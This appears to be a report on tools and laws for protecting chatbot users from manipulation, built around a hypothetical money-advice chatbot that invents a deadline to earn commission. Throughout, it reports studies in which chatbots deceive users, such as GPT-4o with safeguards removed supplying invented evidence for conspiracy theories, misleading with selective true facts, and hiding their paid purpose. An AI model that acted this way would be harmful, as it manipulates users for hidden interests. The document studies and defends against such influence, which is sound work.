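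A few participants admitted they had begun to defer to the watch. One waited for a buzz before judging a claim, and later felt that this had been "too trusting". Another, with a background in physics, noticed that the watch stayed silent during a claim about a car that ran on radio waves, and trusted it less afterwards. Most people can't check a monitor this way, because they rely on it for subjects they know little about.

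Nearly half of the claims in these videos were false, so most of the alerts were correct. In a conversation with a mostly honest chatbot, most flags could be mistaken even if the detector were fairly good, as the previous section showed. If people followed those flags as closely as they followed the watch, they would mainly learn to doubt good advice. Users should at least be able to see the evidence behind a flag. If a "false deadline" flag highlights the sentence that triggered it, Maya can tell that the flag is wrong when she finds the same date in the fund's official documents.

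### What happens after the fiftieth warning

All of these experiments were short, and even an accurate warning may lose its effect with repetition, a process psychologists call habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research by Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018), who used brain scans and eye-tracking to follow people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined as the warnings repeated and partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment on phones, people also became less likely to heed warnings about what apps could access. Both declines were slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

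AI Watchdog showed its users about 13 alerts in a single session, so someone who used it every day would see more than fifty in the first week. Its designers could vary the behaviour of the tool's animated dog, but if people ignore the dog because it has often been wrong, only a more accurate detector would restore their trust.

People may also get tired. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged a long series of news items, and the share of fake items they caught fell from 71.2% in their first ten judgments to 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30. Their accuracy at telling whether an AI had written an item stayed at about 56% throughout. The analysis was exploratory and did not account for people dropping out, so it only weakly suggests that fatigue affects how well people spot fake news but not how well they spot AI writing. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, users would be least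 able to catch false claims late in a long conversation, which is often when they make a decision.

Repetition doesn't always weaken a message. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments on accuracy prompts, with 26,863 people, and found that the effect on what people chose to share did not significantly decline from one headline to the next. Gupta and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment in which correcting false information once didn't help distracted people, but repeating the correction several times did. Neither result covers weeks of use. Effects can also fade without habituation. In the US follow-up by Hoes and colleagues, both the benefits and the extra scepticism were gone after a week.

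### What a long-term trial would have to measure

A trial of influence flags could be modeled on the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which gave people an assistant for everyday use. The trial's chatbot would advise honestly on some subjects and steer people on others. Half of the participants would see flags, which would be wrong at a realistic rate. Because everyone would receive both kinds of advice, the researchers could calculate how often each person rejected good and bad suggestions, and track sensitivity and response bias from week to week.

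The researchers would also need to record whether people read the flags, but a decline in reading wouldn't by itself show that the tool had failed. Maya might stop opening the explanations because she had learned to recognise a false deadline without them. To distinguish learning from habituation, they could leave some manipulative replies unflagged at random. Maya would reject these more often than someone who had never had the tool if she had learned to recognise manipulation, and less often if she had come to depend on the flags or to take a missing flag as approval.

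Asking people to rate every reply would make them unusually careful, so the trial should rely mostly on what they choose and ask for ratings on only a small sample of replies. It should also count how many people turn the tool off, include them in the results, and continue after the flags stop. In *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026) retested people one week after a fact-check in one experiment and four weeks after in another. Retesting Maya at the same intervals after a month with the flags would show whether she had become better at judging advice or just reluctant to take any.

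## Does it help people to see afterwards how their views changed?

Flags and warnings are meant to limit a chatbot's influence before or during a conversation. Stance tracking is mostly used afterwards, when it gives the user a record such as Maya's rise from 30 to 55. People often fail to notice that their own views have changed, which is a good reason to keep such a record. But one person's ratings are noisy, and learning about an influence doesn't reliably undo it. Detailed corrections of what a chatbot got wrong have worked better, at least in the first few minutes.

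### People misremember what they used to think

In 1970, the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own position and then asked some of them what they had thought beforehand. The students' answers resembled their new opinions more than their old ones.

In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students about bussing pupils to different schools to achieve racial integration. They later put students who agreed with each other into small discussion groups, each with someone working for the experimenters who argued for the other side. According to Jeremy Dean's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, many students adopted the opposite view and then misremembered their original one. Those who had supported bussing recalled having opposed it. They also said the discussion had only confirmed what they already thought. Students who hadn't joined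 a discussion remembered their earlier opinions correctly, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the errors.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured how much of a change in their own beliefs people notice. Early in the term, they asked US psychology students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited back some of those with a fairly firm view. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided text about the research, which either supported or contradicted that view. The students rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to reproduce their original answer. In the table, 1 is the firmest version of a student's original view, 5 is unsure and 9 is the opposite extreme.

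| Text the students read | Start of term | After reading | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text agreed with them | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 1, text contradicted them | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 2, text agreed with them | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| Experiment 2, text contradicted them | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In both experiments, students who read a contradicting text moved about 1.8 points towards it, but by their own memory they had moved only 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of the actual change.

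Some of the error arose because Wolfe and Williams invited only students who had given strong answers, and strong answers tend to soften when people answer again. Even students whose text agreed with them remembered having been milder than they were. But the texts were assigned at random, and reading one that contradicted their view moved students' memory of their old answer by a further 1.1 points in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. Students who remembered the text better were no more accurate about their earlier opinion, so careful reading didn't seem to help.

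The psychologist Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people work out an old opinion from what they think now, rather than looking it up in memory. They ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed, and on most subjects they assume they haven't. If he was right, an app can't rely on asking users "Did this conversation change your mind?" at the end. Wolfe and Williams cite three earlier studies in which people's answers to that kind of question did not consistently match their ratings from before and after.

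*Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach their judgments, although their understanding can be inaccurate or incomplete. Maya also has an advantage over the psychology students. Only minutes separate her first message from her last, so she may well remember that she began with doubts about the fund. The case for keeping a record is stronger when she consults an assistant for months.

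### Two ways to keep a record

The simplest way to measure how a conversation changed someone's view is to ask for their view before and after. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate claims on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. The slider could not rest at 50, so everyone had to take a side. Wu and colleagues separately measured how far people moved towards or away from the AI's position and whether they changed sides. Maya's move from 30 to 55 would be a shift of 25 points and a change of side, while a move from 60 to 85 is just as large but involves no change of side.

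A tool probably needs to report both how far a user's rating moved and whether the user changed sides. Very confident responses moved people's ratings but caused fewer changes of side than moderately confident ones, so a tool that reported only changes of side would understate the influence of a confident chatbot. Some participants also moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. Also asking users what the chatbot recommended would help to catch such cases.

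The other method is to infer the user's opinion from what she writes, so she doesn't have to answer questions about it. An experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well this could work. Its 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about a conspiracy theory before and after discussing it with a chatbot. Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). On a sample of 150 posts, the median of the five scores differed from a human reader's score by 11 points on average.

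That is fairly good, but these people were writing specifically about the claim in question, whereas someone chatting about her savings mostly asks questions. In Costello and colleagues' four experiments, participants typed only about 120 words per conversation. What people write for others also differs from what they believe. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, belief in it rose by 23 points, but the share of people who would post in its favour rose by only 9 percentage points, a rise that could have been due to chance. Software that read only the posts would have missed much of the change.

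### How much of the change is noise?

Ratings drift even without persuasion. As an illustration, suppose that each of Maya's ratings has a typical error of 10 points and that the two errors are unrelated. The error in the difference between them is larger than either:

error in the difference = √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

If the errors follow a bell curve, noise alone will produce differences of up to about 28 points in either direction 95% of the time. Maya's 25-point rise falls inside that range, so she couldn't conclude from the record with much confidence that she had changed her mind at all. A nine-point rise after a single reply would be almost no evidence of a change.

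Average shifts are far more reliable than individual ones. In a group of 240 people, about the size of each group in the DISARM experiment, the same rating error would make the average shift uncertain by about 0.9 points (14 ÷ √240). Researchers can therefore easily measure an average shift of 12 or 15 points, although a shift of that size in one person might be only rating error.

The 10-point error is an assumption, but *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of how steady people's answers are. One group in the study rated a US policy on a seven-point scale, watched an unrelated video for seven minutes and rated the policy again. 17.4% changed their answer, and 6.4% moved between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral. The average change across the whole group was 0.24 points, so those who changed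 their answer moved about 1.4 points on average, equivalent to 23 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

After watching an unrelated video, most people gave the same answer as before, but about one in six moved nearly as far as Maya did. Some of those who moved may have kept thinking about the policy and sincerely changed their minds. Those who didn't move may have just remembered their first answer, which would be harder after a month. Small changes also don't show up on a seven-point scale. Still, the pattern suggests that a single margin of error for everyone would be too wide for most users and too narrow for a few.

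Asking more questions would reduce the noise. If Maya rated four differently worded statements about the fund and the errors were unrelated, the error in her average change would fall from 14 points to 7, so a 25-point rise would stand out clearly. But she would have to give eight ratings per conversation, which she might accept when deciding whether to move £8,000 but not when asking for a recipe. Showing her the first rating while she gives the second would also make her answers look steadier, but only because it would encourage her to repeat herself.

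### What the record could do to its reader

That last trick suggests a possible side effect. Maya might see her old 30 and move back towards it because she doesn't like to seem changeable, whether or not the arguments she heard were good.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether reminding people of their old attitude leads to more change or less. Greenwald (1975) contrasts the predictions of two theories about people who come to agree with something they have said or done against their own view. According to dissonance theory, the contradiction makes them uncomfortable, and they change their attitude to relieve the discomfort. A reminder of the old attitude sharpens the contradiction, so it should produce more change. According to self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes from their behaviour when they have little other evidence. A reminder gives them other evidence, so it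 should produce less change. Both predictions apply best to a user who has already committed herself, for instance by typing that she is ready to open an account. A reminder could conceivably backfire by moving her further from her original view.

A record might also make people more open-minded. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people who overlook their own changes of mind may think their beliefs are more fixed than they are, and so avoid information that contradicts them. A user who could see that she had changed her mind several times this year, sometimes for good reasons, might find the next change less threatening, but Wolfe and Williams did not test this.

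The more serious danger is that a record will make a justified change of mind look harmful. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 1,092 people discussed a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. A chatbot that argued for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and one that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1. A chart would show these changes as almost the same size. But their fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false, so the chatbot arguing for the theory was usually misleading people and the one arguing against it was usually helping them.

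Participants' own impressions couldn't make up for this either. They considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. They rated the chatbot that promoted the theories higher for its arguments and for telling them something new, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. A chart of Maya's opinion therefore needs information beside it about what the chatbot told her, and a neutral colour would be better than red.

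### Chatbots that ask people to reflect

The study by Li and colleagues is a good example of people changing their views in a way that needn't cause concern. Before the 1,173 participants discussed their policy in groups of three, some talked for seven minutes to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked what they thought, what they were assuming and how someone on the other side might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched the video.

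| Activity before the group discussion | Changed their rating during the activity | Average movement by the end of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to the neutral chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 points out of 7 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.76 |
| Watching an unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.79 |

A stance tracker would have reported changes of opinion for nearly a third of the people who used a chatbot that never argued with them. By the end of the group discussion, however, all three groups had changed their views by about the same amount and in the same directions. The chatbot seems to have led people to rethink some of their views sooner, when the discussion would have prompted them to do so anyway, but a tracker that stopped at the end of the chat would have attributed all of the change to the AI.

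Li and colleagues don't treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself, because movement during the chat could reflect careful thought or unwanted steering. They take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot was not steering people systematically. That is reasonable, but it depends on having comparison groups, and Maya can't know how her views would have changed if she had spent the same seven minutes watching a video.

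The experiment used these ratings to measure the chatbot's effect and wasn't designed to show whether people benefit from seeing them. Thought-GPS is more relevant to that question. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me*, built it to show people changes in their thinking while they discuss a personal difficulty, such as anxiety, with a chatbot. The chatbot guides them through cognitive restructuring, a talking-therapy technique in which people examine a distressing thought and look for a more balanced one. When the software classifies a message as showing progress, it lights up one of five cards beside the chat, with labels such as "Check the Facts" and "Find a Balanced View". Each card quotes the user's words and explains why they may show progress.

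Fifteen people used Thought-GPS, and 15 others used a version without the cards but still got a summary at the end. People with the cards said they were clearer about how they might change and more motivated to continue, and their anxiety fell further during the session. These estimates are very rough. For example, the odds of a higher clarity rating were about five times as high with the cards, but the plausible range is 1.2 to 27 times.

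One participant said that without the display, the progress "wouldn't have been so apparent to me", which fits the older research on unnoticed changes of mind. Participants were split almost evenly on timing. Some liked seeing a change marked while they could still remember what had led to it. Others said the cards pulled them out of the conversation and would have preferred to see them afterwards. The comparison group's summary didn't include the cards' five categories, so the experiment can't show which timing helps more.

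None of the participants reported in the interviews that they disagreed with a marker, even though Xu and colleagues had not fully validated the software's judgments. Only two people used the buttons for rating whether the markers were right. The markers may all have been accurate, or people may be inclined to accept a confident description of how their own thinking has changed, especially a flattering one. If so, a company could use a stance tracker to exploit that tendency. For example, if Maya wrote that perhaps the fund wasn't so risky after all, the company could congratulate her by lighting up a card that reads "Find a Balanced View".

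Neither of these chatbots was trying to mislead anyone, so the two studies don't show whether a record helps people who have been talking to a chatbot that is trying to mislead them.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

If a record convinces Maya that the chatbot influenced her, she still has to decide how much of her new opinion to keep. The older research suggests that people keep too much.

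In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They gave each person a score unrelated to their performance, and later explained that the scores were fake. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. A likely reason is that people had explained their scores to themselves, perhaps by deciding they were good at reading emotions, and these explanations still seemed true after they learned the scores were fake. A fuller debriefing, in which the experimenters also described perseverance, generally corrected people's mistaken views of their own ability.

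People can also keep relying on corrected information even when they remember the correction, which is called the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had actually been empty. Readers still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation for the fire, such as arson. In Maya's case, deleting the Friday deadline leaves her wondering why the chatbot mentioned it, which the commission would explain.

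According to *Updating false beliefs* (2023), the belief people accepted first usually prevails in memory, whether or not it is accurate, and taking in a correction requires attention and working memory. A correction is therefore badly timed if it arrives while Maya is filling in the account form, because she needs her attention for the form.

One remedy is to ask people to imagine that the evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. In 1984, Charles Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to "consider the opposite" reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. A tool might ask Maya whether she would have treated a single year as a good guide if the fund had fallen by 31% instead of rising.

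The wording probably matters a good deal, because thinking about an argument can itself be persuasive. In *Thinking about Believing*, people who reflected on evidence against their view shifted towards that evidence, even when they reflected only on how the passage was written. A tool that asked Maya to look back over the chatbot's case for the fund might therefore make her find it more convincing. Li and colleagues' written exercise is another reason for caution. Its questions included how an opponent might reason, yet people who answered them alone ended up with slightly more extreme opinions (by 0.14 standard deviations) than people who watched the video. This difference may be a fluke, because the study made so many comparisons.

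Training people in advance is another option. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a game or a video reduced several common biases, including the habit of looking only for evidence that fits one's view. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. But the study tested general reasoning, without anyone trying to sell the participants something.

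### Correcting the chatbot's claims one by one

The most hopeful result in Costello and colleagues' experiments is surprising given this history. It came from a two-stage correction after a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they had probably seen some. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the whole earlier conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and it rebutted the false claims one by one.

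| Average belief, compared with the start | After the chatbot argued for the theory | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −5.8 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −3.2 points |

The correction more than reversed the original effect. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. Both changes are too large to be noise, even by the cautious noise calculation.

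Several features of the experiment made success more likely. The participants had been unsure about the theory beforehand and had held their new belief for only a few minutes. They gave their last rating immediately after the correction, so it isn't known whether belief in the theory returned over the following weeks, as the continued influence effect suggests it might. They had also just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, and some may have felt that they ought to lower their rating. Like DISARM, the second chatbot had inside information, because it could read the first one's instructions.

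Belief ended up lower than it had started, which shows that the correction was itself persuasive. For mostly false theories, that is a good outcome. With a legitimate but risky investment, the same overshoot could convince someone that all funds are scams.

In the fourth experiment, people whose chatbot had argued against the theory also went through the correction, and they kept their new disbelief. The correction therefore reversed the misleading persuasion but not the helpful kind. This could reflect discernment, but nearly all the theories were false, so a second chatbot that attacked every conspiracy theory would have produced the same pattern. A stricter test would include true claims that the first chatbot had wrongly talked people out of.

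Rebutting false claims also doesn't correct true ones that mislead. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. That drop overstates the effect of accuracy alone, because the chatbot often refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. Among the standard model's conversations, the most accurate quarter still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all of them. The chatbot could pick out suggestive facts and leave out their context, a practice known as paltering. The fund's 31% rise is an example, so a list of the chatbot's errors would not include that figure.

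### "You were influenced" and "this was false"

These experiments presented the notice and the rebuttals together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Other debriefings suggest that a notice alone has less effect. Most book buyers who had kept their book still kept it after learning which titles were sponsored, and a debriefing about biased autocomplete did not reverse the shift in its users' opinions. In both cases, people learned that something had steered them, but nobody corrected what they had read.

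The comparison is loose because the subjects differ as much as the debriefings do. A person can stop believing a false claim about aircraft trails, but a reader who now wants a novel has no false belief to give up, however she came to want it. Maya's opinion of the fund combines a factual belief about the deadline, which a correction can settle, with how much risk she is willing to take, which it can't. A chatbot could have shifted both.

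If Maya knew only that her rating rose by 25 points, she would have to guess how much of the rise to undo, like the students who saw misleading population figures. A specific correction would at least tell her which reasons to drop. Part of the rise may be justified, if it came from things the chatbot got right.

An experiment could separate these effects by randomly giving people a chart of their ratings, a notice that the chatbot had steered them, specific corrections or nothing. Some participants would need to have talked to an honest chatbot, and all would need to answer again a month later. A group that received both the chart and the corrections would also be useful, because people who had been misled trusted AI more afterwards and might see no reason to read a list of its errors. Maya, for example, might open the list after seeing that her rating had nearly doubled.

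## Who would run these tools, and what must users be shown today?

The correction in Costello and colleagues' experiments relied on inside information about the first chatbot. Outside a laboratory, the companies that have such information often profit from the influence. An independent monitor can avoid that conflict of interest, but it has access only to the text of the conversation, and users have to trust its operator with their messages. EU law now requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, but it does not generally require anyone to tell them what the system is meant to get them to do.

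### Who could warn Maya?

The money-advice company knows the most, because it wrote the chatbot's instructions and signed the agreement that pays the commission. It could easily write an accurate intent disclosure, but it would lose sales if the disclosure worked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the business or campaign behind a chatbot reports. The company could write "This assistant helps you explore ways to invest", which is true, but Maya would learn nothing about the fund from it.

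The AI company that supplies the model could read the instructions too, though it may not know about the commission. It already processes Maya's messages, so it could check the conversation without sending them anywhere new and protect every customer without any installation. But the money-advice company pays the supplier and could switch to one that interferes less. It would also be odd for the supplier to warn Maya about its own model when it could block any reply it was confident was manipulative. A warning makes more sense when the supplier is unsure, as with a deadline that may be real.

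Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue for a monitor run by a third party, which would not share the chatbot provider's incentives. Such a monitor raises privacy concerns. In a survey they cite, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet their prototype sent every exchange to a classifier on the researchers' server. They chose an open-weight model so that a later version could run on the user's device, but the model they tested has 70 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary phone. A smaller detector running on Maya's device would keep her messages private, though it would probably be less accurate.

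Someone also has to pay for an independent monitor. If a rival investment company paid, the monitor would have an incentive to flag the fund.

### What people can use now

*Safety Nudges* (Yadav, Wedgwood and Smith, 2026), a Chrome extension from Carnegie Mellon University, is the closest thing to an influence flag that the public can install. It sends each turn of a ChatGPT or Claude conversation to another language model, which checks for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and chatbots presenting themselves as human. At the end of July 2026, the Chrome Web Store listed 74 users, and the extension was still an early test version, last updated on 19 May. Yadav and colleagues gave free access codes to selected users. Anyone else needed their own account with OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to language models.

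Yadav and colleagues report no test of whether the nudges change what people believe or do. People who install such an extension are probably already wary of chatbots. The extension wouldn't help Maya, because it doesn't work in her money-advice app. Its users get a second opinion on ChatGPT by sending their conversations to another company.

Earlier browser tools for ordinary websites have a similar gap in their evidence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe Dark Pita, which pointed out dark patterns on a page and let users change them. Its developers tried it with 15 people for two weeks but did not assess whether it changed the participants' behaviour. A version for chatbots could let Maya hide the sentence about Friday, which might be more useful than a label beneath it.

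Large providers' disclosures to users are mostly about advertising. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing adverts to some US users on 9 February 2026, not in January as *Just Ask for a Table* reported. By 11 August it had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts are labelled and usually appear below a reply, and a menu option explains why the user is seeing them. Some financial companies can advertise, but political advertisers cannot.

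These labels show that someone paid for the advert, but they don't cover the reply above it. OpenAI says there is nothing to disclose in the reply, because adverts run on separate systems and advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers. If so, this separation protects users better than a label could, since the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment persuaded people through their replies. But users can't confirm the separation from what they see on the screen.

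The separation also means that, by default, ChatGPT has no access to the adverts shown alongside it, so a user who wants to ask about one must first share it through a menu. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people were much more likely to question the chatbot about advertising than to click the disclosure link. If ChatGPT users do the same without first sharing the advert, the chatbot will answer without information about which one they saw.

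In March, OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that the adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Few dismissals could mean that people like the adverts or that they hardly notice them. Neither the trust measures nor the dismissals show whether the labels help anyone resist an advert.

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* reports that researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, criticised these pop-ups. Users could choose "keep chatting" or "this was helpful", but couldn't say that the reminder hadn't helped. A break may give users time to think, but the reminder doesn't show them how the chatbot has influenced them.

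The same researchers suggest showing users how much time and money they have spent on a service. Like stance tracking, this would require no judgment about the chatbot's motives. It would also be cheap to build, but a company that earns more from longer sessions has little reason to display these totals prominently.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, it requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Their only change to Article 50 concerned codes of practice for AI-generated content, so the duty to identify chatbots stayed the same.

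The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to the content they generate. Chatbot notices had no such grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Maya's savings are in pounds, so EU law may not protect her, but it would protect the same app's customers in Dublin. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) indicate what those customers would see. One prominent notice is usually enough, but providers will probably need to add reminders for riskier uses, including financial advice and AI companions. The app might therefore keep telling people that they are talking to an AI, although telling people this made no detectable difference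 to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. If a customer asked whether the adviser was human, the chatbot would have to say that it was an AI, but Article 50 does not require it to answer a question about commission.

Under the guidelines, AI agents that act for someone, for instance by negotiating or making purchases, should disclose whom they represent as well as that they are AI. Even if the money-advice chatbot counted as an agent, it might name only the app's owner, which Maya already knows, and not the company that pays the commission.

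The rules cover other kinds of influence less fully. The guidelines exclude autocomplete from the duty to identify interactive AI systems, so that duty would not apply to the slanted writing tool in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments. A business that uses AI to recognise people's emotions must tell them that the system is operating, but the Commission says it need not explain the system's purpose. Such a notice would still have left participants in Wei and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment wondering what the chatbot was doing with their data.

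Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions for the ban, all of which must be met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An invented deadline that pushed many customers into an unsuitable fund might meet these conditions, but a regulator would have to establish each one, and users would get no warning in the meantime.

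A company can't escape this ban by disclosing what it is doing. Under the Commission's guidelines, complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on subliminal techniques still applies when people know about the techniques but cannot resist them.

Consumer law also applies. According to the guidelines, a separate EU directive prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, which could cover a chatbot that promotes a fund without mentioning its fees.

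### Political adverts and companion chatbots

The closest EU model for disclosing more than identity is Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Anyone who publishes a political advert must label it with the name of the sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and any linked election, referendum or law. The label must also state whether the advertiser used personal data to target the message. A fuller notice must give the amount spent.

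The regulation may cover some AI chatbots, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that it does not govern them. Its definition of an advertisement covers messages prepared or delivered "by any means" that are designed to influence votes or legislation, usually for payment or as part of a campaign. A campaign's chatbot that argues for a bill seems to fit, unless replies that a model composes for one person don't count as advertisements. Even if the regulation did apply, users would learn who sponsored the chatbot and which bill it concerned, but not necessarily which side it would take or how it would argue.

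US states have mostly required reminders. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

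A 2025 Utah law on mental-health chatbots comes closer to addressing Maya's problem. Such a chatbot must identify any advert it shows during a conversation and disclose any sponsorship or business affiliation behind it. Under a similar rule, a money-advice chatbot would have to disclose the commission.

| Rule | That it is an AI | Who is behind it | Its purpose | Its tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
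| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | Only for agents, in the Commission's view | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No | No | No, but it bans some |
| Regulation 2024/900 | No | Yes, including who paid | Partly, through the linked vote or law | Only whether personal data helped to target it |
| New York and California companion laws | Yes | No | No | No |
| Utah mental-health chatbot law | Yes | Yes, for adverts | Partly, by identifying adverts | No |

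### Should companies have to disclose a chatbot's aims?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators should address the purpose of a persuasive chatbot. In their experiment, disclosing the chatbot's intent halved persuasion, which is the best evidence for requiring such a disclosure. A disclosure also avoids the main weakness of influence flags, because it doesn't depend on software recognising manipulation from text.

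A company could still misstate its aims, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. For Maya's app, an auditor could compare the disclosure with the chatbot's instructions, which mention the fund, and with the company's contracts, which mention the commission. Test conversations might reveal a preference the chatbot picked up in training, which neither the instructions nor the contracts would mention.

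The political advertising rules offer a partial template. Sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their declarations, and advertising firms must keep records for seven years. Firms must also make sponsors correct obvious errors, but a plausible lie could go unnoticed. A false disclosure might be worse than none, because if Maya read that the assistant earned nothing from its recommendations, she would have a reason to trust it more.

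Honest campaigns could lose influence as well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might use chatbots to inform people and build support for good policies. In their experiment, the disclosure also made people feel about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, and a public-health agency might reasonably worry about the same reaction. But the card in the experiment revealed that the chatbot had been ordered to hide its purpose. An honest agency's card would reveal no such order, so the agency might lose less influence.

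The experiment may also understate the downside of showing the card, because participants had to chat for at least two rounds. Someone who saw the card in everyday life could close the chat window. That would be a loss if the chatbot had useful advice about vaccines, though it might be the best outcome for Maya.

A mandate could also shift responsibility from the company to the user. If Maya bought the fund after reading a card about the commission, the company could argue that she knew what she was doing. The company might also push harder, as advisers did in Cain and colleagues' coin experiment after disclosing their conflict. Any mandate should therefore state, as the AI Act does, that disclosure doesn't make harmful manipulation lawful.

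Requiring a card for every persuasive chatbot would probably be a mistake. Most people already know that a shop's chatbot is there to sell them something, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that people can stop noticing repeated disclosures. A narrower duty would apply only when the operator gains from a particular choice and the user would not expect the operator to gain. This would cover an adviser with a hidden commission and a campaign that presents its chatbot as a neutral source of information.

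Someone other than the company could show the disclosure. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, people felt less pressure to follow a conflicted adviser when the disclosure came from someone else. A company could file its statement with a regulator, and the user's phone or browser could display it without reading the conversation. Nobody has tested this with chatbots. But Maya would learn about the commission before the chatbot's first reply, without sending her messages to another company. The money-advice company would be liable if its statement were false.
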